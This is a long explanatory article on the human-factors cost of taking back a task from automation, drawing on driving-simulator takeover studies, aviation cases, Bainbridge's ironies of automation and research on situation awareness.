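# What it costs a person to take back a task from automation

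## What a handback is and how its cost is measured

A handback is the moment when automation returns control of a task to a person. It happens when an autopilot disconnects, a chemical plant drops out of automatic mode, or a car reaches roadworks that its software cannot handle. It also happens when an AI agent (a system built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or files) stops partway and leaves the rest to its user. For a while afterwards, the person usually works more slowly, knows less about the current situation, and makes more mistakes than someone who had been doing the task all along. The extra time, errors and effort are the transition cost of the handback. "Handoff" is a broader term for any transfer of unfinished work from one worker to another, including between two people at a change of shift.

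### A driver gets the wheel back

Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, staged handbacks for 20 drivers in a motion simulator at the University of Iowa. The simulated car drove itself down a highway while the driver answered trivia questions on a tablet, hoping for a $15 bonus. Then a chime and a sign on the display signaled the driver to switch the automation off. In most of these events, a problem such as a work zone or a slow vehicle was 5 or 10 seconds ahead. Drivers took control by pressing a button or the brake pedal, on average 4.13 seconds after the chime.

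The chime is a takeover request, a signal that the person must resume control. The 5 or 10 seconds are the time budget, the time from the request until the driver must be in control. The 4.13 seconds are the takeover time, the time from the request to the driver's first controlling action. If there is no request, takeover time starts at the critical event.

Drivers took longer to resume normal driving than to press the button. In many cases, more than 20 seconds passed before they were watching the road normally, and their steering took up to 30 seconds to settle. The gaze figure is probably too high, because Schwarz and colleagues computed it over a running 17-second window, which early on can still include time the driver spent looking at the tablet. Even if the true figure is much lower, drivers had the wheel for some time before they were attending to the road.

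During that gap, the driver lacks situation awareness. The usual definition, which the engineer Mica Endsley sets out in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, has three levels. The first is perception, such as seeing a van ahead and a car in the mirror. The second is comprehension, such as grasping that the van is much slower and the distance is shrinking. The third is projection, such as anticipating that the car in the mirror will be alongside in five seconds, so the driver has to change lanes now or wait. A driver looking up from a tablet can perceive the other vehicles in a glance or two, but needs longer to judge their speeds and their drivers' intentions, which only show over time.

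Researchers describe this driver as "out of the loop", the loop being the engineer's control loop of sensing, acting and sensing the result. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces the phrase back at least to a 1972 patent on computer control of aircraft. The paper came from a working group of academics, officials and carmakers, who disagreed about what the loop was but settled on two tests, physical control and monitoring. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who monitors while the car steers is "on the loop", and one who is not monitoring the situation is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. By that definition, a driver can complete a takeover and still be out of the loop. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people are worse at noticing trouble and at taking over after automation has been doing a task for them.

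How much of a task a person has to take back depends on how much of it the machine was doing. Automation can take on four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the Iowa car, the driver had to take back all four at once, which meant detecting the cones, working out that the lane was closed, deciding to move left and turning the wheel. Other systems take on only some of the stages. A parking sensor, for example, gathers information and leaves the rest to the driver. Endsley divides the work a little differently, into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it.

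### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of this research builds on an argument Lisanne Bainbridge made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about process plants, with a few examples from the flight deck. By "irony" she meant a result directly opposite to the one people expected. Designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. As a result, the person they did not trust with the routine work has to monitor the machine and handle the abnormal cases.

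Those cases need skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge gives the example of moving a process from one steady level to another. An experienced operator does this smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and makes the output oscillate around the target. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like the inexperienced operator, who also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged correction a minute ago. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people best retrieve what they use often, and they learn this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

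Besides skill, the operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge had noticed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. They used that time to build up predictions and half-made decisions (this tank is filling, so that valve will need attention soon). Someone who has to take over suddenly from automation doesn't have that time, and at first can act only on minimal information. A handback therefore requires more than average skill at a moment when something is probably wrong, even though the operator is less practised than average and has an out-of-date picture of the process.

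How much this matters depends on how long the process can wait. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where the process can run for several minutes unattended, the operator has time to work out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. When the time available falls between these extremes, operators might "buy time" with responses they had practiced on a simulator until they could perform them without thinking.

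Bainbridge's paper offers more argument than evidence. The operators who came in early were relieving other people, not machines, and she gave no figures for how they would have done without the extra time. Separate experiments had to test her argument about skill loss. But the structure of her argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed cases from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Bainbridge's last irony suggests why greater reliability does not remove them. The less often a system needs a person, the less practice that person gets, so the most successful systems may need the most training. Employers can't avoid this by hiring unskilled people just to watch. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), such people would not know what they were looking at or for, and would be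 useless if they had to take over.

### Kinds of handback

Switching off cruise control on an empty motorway is also a handback, though it demands almost nothing of the driver. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) sorts transfers of control by who starts them, who has control afterwards, and whether they are mandatory. The cruise-control driver starts the handback and could skip it without harm. A driver who sees that the automation is failing also starts it, but has no choice. The paper counts every handback started by the car as mandatory, on the grounds that software follows rules and has no preferences. The rule need not involve danger. For example, some traffic-jam assistants switch off after 10 to 30 seconds without hands on the wheel.

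Lu and colleagues consider handbacks riskier when the machine starts them, because whoever starts a transfer is usually ready for what follows, while a driver on the receiving end may not be. This is sensible for the cruise-control case, but it fits silent failures badly. If the automation fails without a signal and the driver notices and takes the wheel, the driver counts as having started the handback, so it falls in the safer class even though the failure came as a surprise. The scheme also leaves out failures that the driver never notices, because it covers only completed transfers.

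The amount of warning the person gets is therefore worth considering separately. The Iowa drivers knew they would leave the highway at a certain exit, and the requests for that scheduled handback began 30 seconds ahead. The handback for the slow vehicle was unscheduled but announced, with 5 or 10 seconds' notice. Schwarz and colleagues did not test silent failures, though they called them particularly concerning. In a silent failure, the person must first notice that a handback has happened. That requires monitoring, which Bainbridge thought people would do badly.

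### The measures

Takeover time is the most common measure and looks the simplest. Under the international standard for automated driving, as Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) describe it in *When terminology hinders research*, it fits into a small piece of arithmetic:

- driving recovery time = takeover time + intervention time
- remaining action time = time budget − driving recovery time

Intervention time is how long the driver needs to carry out the right manoeuvre. With a time budget of 10 seconds, a takeover time of 4 seconds and a lane change that takes 3 seconds, the driver has 3 seconds to spare.

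Researchers have not agreed on when to stop timing a takeover. In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and listed ten different end points for takeover time. One research group stopped timing when the steering wheel had turned by a quarter of a degree, another at ten degrees. The terms vary too. Maggi and colleagues point out that one of the most cited papers in the field used "take-over time" to mean the time budget, which is how much warning the driver gets. In another scheme, "handback" means the driver giving control to the car, the reverse of its meaning here. Anyone comparing takeover times from different laboratories has to check the end points and definitions first.

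A long takeover time is not always a cost. At the scheduled exit in Iowa, the largest group of drivers used the time they had, taking over after about 22 seconds, some two seconds after the last and most urgent of three alerts. Schwarz and colleagues also cite a test-track study in which drivers responded to an urgent alert in a little over 2 seconds and to a four-stage alert in 17 seconds.

The other measures cover what happens after takeover time ends. One is the time until control is stable, which was the 30 seconds of unsettled steering in Iowa. Another is quality of control, or how well the person does until then. Driving researchers often measure it by the smallest time to collision (how many seconds remained before a crash if both vehicles kept their speed), how far the car wandered within its lane, and how hard the driver braked or swerved. In Bainbridge's plant, the equivalent of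 wandering in the lane would be the output swinging around its target. A third measure is errors, which are discrete events such as a collision, a missed mirror check, or a wrong command.

Studies have to report speed and quality separately because taking a task back faster can mean doing it worse. Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment by Gold's group that gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both conditions, but with five seconds' warning they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. A driver who takes two seconds longer to take over may have spent them looking for a car that a faster driver could hit. A single score would hide this, as does reporting speed alone. Cao and colleagues excluded 21 of the 107 papers they read in full because those papers had no objective measure of quality.

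None of this directly shows what the driver knows. The best-known method for measuring that is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation, asks questions about all three levels of awareness, and compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation at that moment. A driver might have to say where the nearest vehicles are, which of them is closing in, and whether the left lane will be free in five seconds. In ship simulators, a trainee might answer a projection question by predicting conflicts or hazards over the next 10 to 15 minutes (Seaways, 2024).

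In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley reported two studies that tested whether freezing the task changes how people behave, among other questions of validity, and found that the freezes did not intrude on normal behaviour. Some critics still object that the answers depend on memory as well as awareness, and the method can't be used in a real aircraft, which can't be frozen in flight. There is less agreement on how to measure awareness outside the simulator. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, note that testers often require a system to maintain or improve awareness but have no single standard way to measure it. Many experimenters use eye tracking instead. The Iowa team treated the return of gaze as a minimum for the return of awareness, which seems right, since a driver can look at a van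 without working out what it is about to do.

To show a cost, any measure has to be compared with a manual baseline, which is how a person who never left the task handles the same event. Manual drivers need time to react too, so the cost of a 4-second takeover is less than 4 seconds. Handbacks also tend to come at hard moments, when anyone might make mistakes, so it would be unfair to blame the automation for all of them. Merat and colleagues count drivers as out of the loop if they respond to an impending collision later or less efficiently than in manual driving. Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does by hand just after automation has stopped. The transition cost is how far that performance falls below the manual baseline.

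A driver who has been steering all along hears no chime, so timing for both groups has to start at the event. An early chime then gives the returning driver a warning that the manual driver lacks. Many studies avoid this problem by having no manual group. In Iowa, Schwarz and colleagues compared steering in the first half-minute after each takeover with steering in the second half-minute. That can show when drivers settled down, but not whether they had returned to driving as they would have if the car had never taken over.

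## Why people lose track of a task while automation does it

The Iowa drivers didn't know what was on the road because they were answering trivia questions. But people also lose track of automated tasks when watching them is their whole job. Endsley attributes this to fading vigilance, complacency, changed feedback, and the switch from acting to watching. (She also lists loss of skill, but that concerns what people can do more than what they know at a given moment.) Several of these causes often occur together, but each predicts a different kind of problem when the person takes the task back, and a chime that fixes one may not help with another.

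### Not looking, or not looking enough

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention when little happens. Bainbridge thought that even a highly motivated person could not keep it up for much more than half an hour. Researchers have since found the same decline in attention in people who monitor semi-automated trains and industrial processes, or who watch computer networks for intruders. Endsley also cites a finding that people rate the workload of monitoring as high.

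If vigilance were the main problem, taking back a task should be harder the longer automation has been doing it, and hardest when the automation fails without warning. A takeover request would remove much of the difficulty because the chime brings the person's attention back, but the person still wouldn't know what they missed while their mind was elsewhere.

Complacency means checking automation too little because it has worked well so far. A complacent operator can be awake and busy. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that took off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew relied on an automatic warning to catch that mistake and did not check for themselves, and the warning failed. All but one of the people on board died. The word "complacency"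 sounds like blame, which isn't always fair, because someone with three jobs and a machine that does one of them well has good reason to spend their time on the other two.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced complacency in the laboratory, using 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the first of two experiments, participants steered and managed fuel by hand in 30-minute sessions while an automatic system dealt with faults on a set of gauges. Participants had to catch any faults the system missed. For some people, the system caught a constant share of the faults, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were doing much worse. They caught about a third of the faults it missed, while people with the varying system caught about four-fifths.

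In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, whether the system's reliability was constant or varied. The vigilance explanation doesn't fit this result well, since people with nothing to do but watch should have been the first to lose focus. The busy participants seem instead to have given less attention to a system whose behaviour never changed. But participants watched for only half an hour, and vigilance may matter more on a night shift.

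Parasuraman and his co-workers measured whether people noticed failures, not how well they ran a task afterwards, so any lesson about taking back a task is an inference. The people most at risk would be those who have other work to do and whose automation has behaved the same way for a while. After taking the task back, they would have to find out basic facts, such as what the gauges read, before working out what those facts mean.

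### What the automation hides

Even an attentive person can know only what the system lets them see or feel. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 on which an engine gradually failed over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would have had to push harder and harder against the controls to stay on course, and so would probably have felt the problem before the jet stalled.

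Automation can hide information about decisions in the same way. *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993) discusses expert systems, programs that recommend a choice by applying rules. Pilots used to know how far to trust a reading because they knew which sensor it came from and what that sensor tended to get wrong. An expert system merges the readings into a recommendation, so the pilot no longer sees which parts of it rest on weak data. A pilot who has to decide alone later in the flight may need that information.

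The crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how hard it can be to tell a lapse of attention from a poor display. As Endsley recounts, the crew meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo, marked R on the map, and entered R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R was a beacon called Romeo, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. They turned back towards the right course but kept descending, apparently with no idea how close the ground was. The display clearly showed their sideways path, but not the terrain or their height relative to it.

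The confusion was, as Endsley says, a failure of comprehension, the second level of situation awareness, but closer attention to that display would not have revealed the mountains. If missing feedback causes gaps like this one, a person taking back a task will know what the display showed but may be wrong about everything else, however carefully they were watching. They may also inherit a problem that has been growing unseen, as the 747 pilot did. A better display would have shown them the problem from the start, while an earlier chime would only give them more time to look for it.

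### Detecting a change by hand and by eye

A person who steers something gets feedback through their hands as well as their eyes. In the 1970s, researchers disagreed about whether this made people who steer better at detecting faults than people who only watch. Young found in an experiment that people who only watched took two to five times as long to notice a change in the system as people who were steering. Ephrath found the opposite in a simulated landing, where participants missed fewer failures, and caught them sooner, on the axis that the autopilot was flying. Wickens and Kessel tried to explain the conflict in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures* (1977).

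The participants were five men in basic flight training. In one role, each man used a stick to keep a cursor on a target that wandered around a small screen. In the other, he watched an autopilot do it, adjusted so that its average error matched his own. Now and then the computer changed how the cursor responded. Normally the stick mainly set the cursor's speed, but after the change it mainly set its acceleration, which made the cursor harder to stop in the right place. The man pulled a trigger when he noticed the change. If he didn't, the computer began returning the system to normal after six seconds. Each man faced 30 changes in each role with no other task, and 60 more while also balancing a second, unstable cursor with his other hand.

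All five men noticed changes faster when steering than when watching. Wickens and Kessel describe them as only slightly less accurate when steering, using a measure that takes false alarms into account, but the difference in the share of changes they caught was larger. With no second task, the men caught on average 48 per cent of the changes when steering and 69 per cent when watching, with similar rates of false alarms. The speed advantage applies only to the changes they caught.

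Wickens and Kessel attributed the faster detection to the men's own hand movements. After a change, a man who was steering moved the stick faster to keep the cursor on target, and he could feel himself doing it. The recordings showed this extra movement before he pulled the trigger. The men who were steering detected changes at a high rate for the first second or so and then at a lower rate, perhaps because the feel of the stick helped only briefly. The autopilot didn't adapt to the change, so its errors on the screen grew, and the watchers' detections built up more steadily. A controller who adapts well removes some of the visible evidence of a fault, and an earlier researcher had noticed people adjusting successfully to a change without realising that anything had changed.

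This may explain Ephrath's result. The failures in his study were gradual drifts off the flight path, which a pilot could correct without learning a new way of steering, so steering by hand gave the pilot little information about them. Ephrath attributed the result to the extra workload of steering. But Wickens and Kessel found that a second task did not reduce the controllers' advantage in detection speed, and according to *Lessons Lost*, a review of failure-detection research, Ephrath and Curry later concluded that the pilot's role, steering or monitoring, affected detection separately from its workload.

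In the 1977 experiment, the same men did both jobs, so what they learned by steering could have helped them when they watched. Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, therefore divided 18 men into three groups for six days. One group steered for three days and then watched for three. A second did the reverse, and a third watched throughout. To combine speed and accuracy, they used a single score:

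- detection score = 10 × accuracy − detection time in seconds

Accuracy runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, and someone who guessed after five seconds would get a combined score of 0. In the first three days, the men who steered were faster and more accurate, and their lead in the combined score was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment.

When the groups switched jobs, the men who had steered first were better at watching than men who had never steered. The group that watched throughout did not improve in its second three days, so familiarity with the laboratory probably wasn't the reason. Men who had watched first did somewhat better than complete beginners on their first test day of steering, but the difference had disappeared by the second day. The published version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic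 Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), reports the same one-way transfer. Each group had six men, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the result fits Bainbridge's worry about operators who would come to automated plants without ever having run one by hand.

Wickens and Kessel's theory suggests why returning control to someone does not immediately restore their advantage in detecting faults. To detect a fault, a person needs information about how the system is behaving now and a mental model of how it normally behaves. Taking hold of the stick immediately provides information about the system's current behavior, but a person who has only ever watched may lack the mental model and so be unable to tell whether the stick feels wrong or merely unfamiliar. These experiments concern what people learn while acquiring a task, so they don't show how quickly an experienced operator's model goes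 out of date during an hour of automation.

### Deciding and watching someone else decide

Many automated tasks have no control stick to feel. In 1995, two years after their fighter study, Endsley and Kiris tested whether people would still lose track of a task if the screen looked the same and they were paying attention. They suspected that people lose track because they process the information passively. Someone watching a computer decide can take in the facts without comparing the options or relating each fact to the goal, as they would if they had to make the decision themselves. Psychologists have found something similar in memory experiments, where people remember words they came up with themselves better than words they only read.

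The experiment used a car navigation task with an expert system to help. In one problem, from Endsley and Kiris's 1993 study, a driver at the edge of town is running late, can use only four gallons of fuel, and has to choose one of three roads. The fastest route takes 2 hours 10 minutes but needs 4.2 gallons. A second takes 20 minutes longer and needs 3.2 gallons, and the third is slower than both but uses slightly less fuel than the second. The expert system gives the second route a 63 per cent probability of being the best choice.

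In the 1995 experiment, the expert system's role varied across five levels of control:

- the person decided without help
- the system made a suggestion and the person decided
- the system decided but needed the person's agreement before acting
- the system decided and acted unless the person vetoed it
- the system decided and acted while the person watched.

Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had only been watching took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. When asked about the situation, the watchers could still report the facts but were worse at saying what those facts meant for the journey, which may explain why they were slower. In Endsley's terms, they had kept the first level of awareness and lost some of the second. The loss was smaller for participants who had kept more control.

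The two researchers concluded by elimination that passive processing was the most likely cause. The displays had not changed, so lost feedback could not explain the difference. The watchers knew the basic facts, so they had not stopped looking. The remaining explanation was that they had not been making the decisions. On this account, they spent the extra time after the failure working out the meaning of information they already had.

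This argument makes complacency seem easier to rule out than it is. A person who trusts the expert system may read every line of a problem and see no reason to solve it. They would then know the facts but not their implications, which is the pattern the experiment found. The design can therefore separate passive processing from inattention and poor displays, but not from a reasonable choice to leave the problem to the system. Raising the level of automation also changed three things at once: who proposed the options, who chose between them, and whether the person had to respond at all.

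A more direct test would ask some watchers to commit to their own answer before seeing the system's. If they recovered as quickly as people who had been deciding by hand, the benefit would come mainly from thinking through the choice, not from carrying it out. If they were still slow, that would strengthen the case that people have to act on a decision and deal with the result to keep track of the task.

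### Whether careful watching is enough

People who watch carefully seem to notice failures fairly well. Parasuraman's participants detected failures efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only job, and Wickens and Kessel's five men caught more changes when watching than when steering, though they were slower. But in the 1982 result, people who had learned by steering caught more changes and caught them faster than those who had not, so doing a task first may make someone better at watching it.

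The 1995 experiment suggests that attention to the facts is not enough for a person to know what to do next. How people monitor the system may be part of the reason. Idaszak and Hulin (1989) distinguished active from passive monitoring and linked passive monitoring to training operators to give a set response to a set signal. They argued that operators trained this way have trouble moving from routine scanning to diagnosing and correcting a fault. An active monitor might keep asking what the system should do next and whether it is doing it, which involves much of the thinking that manual control requires.

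Leaving people a real part of the task may also help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when a computer found and identified the target but left them to release the weapon than they did under full automation. This fits the idea that having to act keeps people engaged. But the responses were measured while the automation was running, so they don't show that the pilots would have taken over better after a failure.

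Only some kinds of activity keep a person aware of a task. The Cali crew were busy entering routes and changing the approach, but neither task kept them aware of the terrain. If awareness depends on working with the specific facts a later decision will need, a driver who has watched the road throughout an automated journey should see a slow van immediately on taking the wheel but still need a moment to decide how to respond.

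## How long drivers need to take over and to understand the road

When a chime signals a driver who is reading to take over, the driver has to notice it, look up, put down the magazine, move their hands and feet to the controls, and steer or brake. Drivers usually take their first deliberate action within a few seconds, but understanding what the traffic around them is doing can take 20 seconds or more.

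### From the alert to the first action

Gold's group gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle and timed the early steps separately. On average, drivers looked away from their other task after 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, and checked their mirrors after about 3 seconds, according to *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017). They first steered or braked after 2.1 seconds with the shorter warning and 2.9 seconds with the longer one, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. Many of the drivers with 5 seconds' warning were therefore probably steering or braking before they had looked in a mirror.

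Drivers take about the same time to get physically ready in most situations. Liang and colleagues cite two studies that found little difference between takeover scenarios, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. The time drivers then take to act varies more. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2025 experiment, found a similar division. Drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and pressed the switch sooner, but their awareness did little to explain takeover time once the analysis accounted for their spare mental capacity. Drivers with less spare capacity were consistently slower to make a conscious response.

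Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way. This is better than measuring only until a hand touches the wheel, but a driver can still brake on purpose without knowing whether braking is right.

### What makes a takeover faster or slower

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of that range comes from differences between the tasks. In one study, people had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds. In the condition with the longest mean, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it.

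To find out what caused the differences, Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone, and averaged the differences. Because everything else stayed the same, these comparisons can show cause and effect, but each uses only 4 to 17 studies.

They then correlated the mean takeover times with 18 features of the studies, such as the drivers' ages and the kind of alert. This analysis uses far more data, but the effects of features that tend to occur together are hard to separate. For example, takeovers that called for a complicated response tended to be faster than simple ones. Zhang and colleagues doubt that complexity speeds people up, because complicated responses usually come up in emergencies, when people act quickly anyway.

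Their last method was a statistical model that estimates the effects of several features at once and allows for some studies having generally longer or shorter times than others. It predicts the natural logarithm of takeover time:

- ln(takeover time) = constant + the effects of the conditions + a term for the study + random error

Because the model uses the logarithm of takeover time, each condition multiplies that time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. In the baseline case, the driver is looking at a screen without holding it, in a car that does not need monitoring, and has no other traffic to consider. The model predicts that an urgent takeover with an audible alert would then take 2.15 seconds. Holding the device multiplies this by 1.26, giving 2.71 seconds. When urgency is low, the same driver would take 3.43 seconds without a device in hand and about 4.3 with one. Holding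 the device therefore adds nearly 0.6 seconds when the takeover is urgent and nearly 0.9 when it is not, but this difference follows from the form of the model and was not tested separately.

The table compares the results of the first and last methods, in seconds. The model's figures all start from the baseline case.

| Change in conditions | Average difference within studies | Difference in the model |
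|---|---|---|
| More time available, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 | +1.28 |
| Holding a device | +1.33 | +0.56 |
| Doing a visual task hands-free | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 | +0.43 |
| Sound in the alert | −1.41 (against a visual-only alert) | −0.51 |
| Vibration in the alert | −1.41 (against a visual-only alert) | −0.35 (added to sound) |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 | not included |

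The within-study figures for traffic, sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies, so their exact sizes mean little. The directions of the effects are more reliable because the two methods agree on them.

Holding something slows drivers more than looking at it does. In another experiment, Zhang's group found that drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the wheel than to perceive the alert and think about it, especially when their arms had far to go. Tasks that occupied only the driver's ears or mind had no clear effect on takeover time. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, supports this. Tasks that used the eyes and mind lengthened takeovers, and tasks that also used the hands lengthened them more. Drivers should therefore take over faster with a phone in a dashboard holder than with one in the hand,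 though they still have to look back at the road.

Practice affects takeover time about as much as holding a device does. Drivers were around a second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Most drivers in laboratory studies get plenty of practice. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, each driver took over nine times, each time after only 30 to 60 seconds of automation. Averages over repeated trials probably underestimate how long someone would take after their car had driven itself without trouble for three months.

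The type of alert matters mainly because a driver can miss a purely visual one. A sound reaches people wherever they are looking, and a vibration can reach someone absorbed in a film. But if drivers already look up half a second after an alert, a better alert cannot save much more time than that. Alerts that indicated where the hazard was did not make takeovers faster, though they might help drivers choose what to do. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers instead of inventing new alerts.

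Age made no consistent difference to takeover time, even in studies that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. This is surprising because simple reactions slow with age. Older drivers may make up for this by being more cautious and taking over promptly even when they could wait. Results vary between studies, however. Liang and colleagues cite one in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds to take over, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger ones.

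### Slow drivers and hasty ones

Whether a car crashes depends on how quickly its own driver takes over, and that driver may be much slower than average. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time in a condition and its standard deviation, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times vary more. The averages are a poor guide to the one driver in a thousand who is asleep. They may also be too low, because they usually exclude drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot be used to work out how much warning would be safe.

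Takeover times vary widely between drivers even when nothing is wrong. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control in situations with no urgency, after either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who had been reading were generally slower, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton argue that carmakers should design for this range instead of for the mean or median driver. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), describes a spike in workload when the change of task is sudden, but the workload ratings for these unhurried takeovers were at a comfortable level.

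The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports a larger experiment, with data from 87 drivers in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. Each driver took over several times after a few minutes of automation, during which they watched a film, played Tetris, read, did a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. Drivers were told to take control "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so". Average takeover times ranged from about 3 seconds with no activity to about 5 seconds with a handheld phone.

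Those averages are well within the 10 seconds that a United Nations regulation allows drivers using automated lane-keeping systems before the car begins to bring itself to a safe stop. Individual takeovers in the experiment ranged from 0.70 seconds to 24.40 seconds, the slowest by a driver who had been reading a magazine. The slow drivers might still have met a 10-second deadline on the road, since the experiment gave them up to 30 seconds and nobody had told them about the rule. Some drivers with no other activity took as long as 15 seconds, and may have been studying the road before taking over.

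The fast drivers were not necessarily ready either. At UCL, only 12 per cent of drivers fully stopped using the handheld phone before they began to drive. Others left the game running or kept glancing at it, and some drivers with a phone in a dashboard holder started driving with the film still playing. All of these count as completed takeovers when takeover time is measured.

At Loughborough, 83 per cent of drivers fully put the handheld phone away. The difference from UCL may be partly due to the procedure. UCL drivers took control by moving the wheel or a pedal, while Loughborough drivers had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to hand over control, which may have prompted them to get ready. This is only a guess, because the Loughborough group had only 24 drivers and the simulators also differed, but it would be easy to test.

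These times are harder to compare with those on real roads, because only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from an analysis they cite of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real danger may make people quicker. But manufacturers' test drivers are usually there to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to those of a commuter reading the news.

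### Working out what the traffic is doing

Lu, Coster and de Winter measured how long people need to understand a traffic scene, without having them drive. They showed 34 people at an engineering university animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane with four or six other cars nearby. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on an overhead view of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or moving at the same speed.

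Viewers learned different things at different rates:

- They made fewer mistakes about which lane a car was in after 3 seconds than after 1, but longer clips brought no further improvement.
- Their count of the cars improved up to about 7 seconds.
- Their placing of the cars improved up to about 12 seconds.
- Their judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

To check that some scenes weren't simply easier than others, Lu and colleagues made two versions of each clip, with the same ending but different lengths, and showed them to different groups. In 23 of the 24 pairs, the people who saw the longer version judged speed more accurately.

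Viewers had to find a car and then follow it for a while before they could judge its speed. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. In the first few seconds, viewers looked about equally at the road ahead and the mirrors. Later they looked mostly at the road ahead, perhaps because they had located the cars and begun following particular ones.

The 20-second figure comes from clips in which the speed differences were small. The viewer's car travelled at 28 metres per second, about 100 kilometres an hour, and every other car was within 2.5 metres per second of that speed. At the largest difference, a car behind gains 7.5 metres in three seconds, which is hard to see in a mirror. A lorry doing half the viewer's speed, or a stationary queue, would be much easier to judge. The figure therefore applies better to decisions such as whether there is room to change lanes in front of a slightly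 faster car, and does not mean that drivers need 20 seconds to notice that they are about to hit something.

In other ways, the experiment probably underestimates the time drivers need. The viewers knew that questions were coming, had no other task to put down, were wide awake, watched cars that never braked or changed lanes, and did not have to steer. They also could not tell how well they had done. Those who felt they had had enough time were no more accurate than those who felt rushed, which is a problem for any system that relies on drivers to take over when they feel ready.

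*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel and colleagues, 2016) came closer to real driving. Participants resumed control in a simulator 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a place where a hazard, such as a pedestrian, might be hidden. A comparison group drove by hand throughout. Lu and colleagues report that drivers who took over needed at least 8 seconds to detect the hidden pedestrian as accurately as the comparison group. This is one of the few estimates in this area with a proper manual baseline, and it is about three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis.

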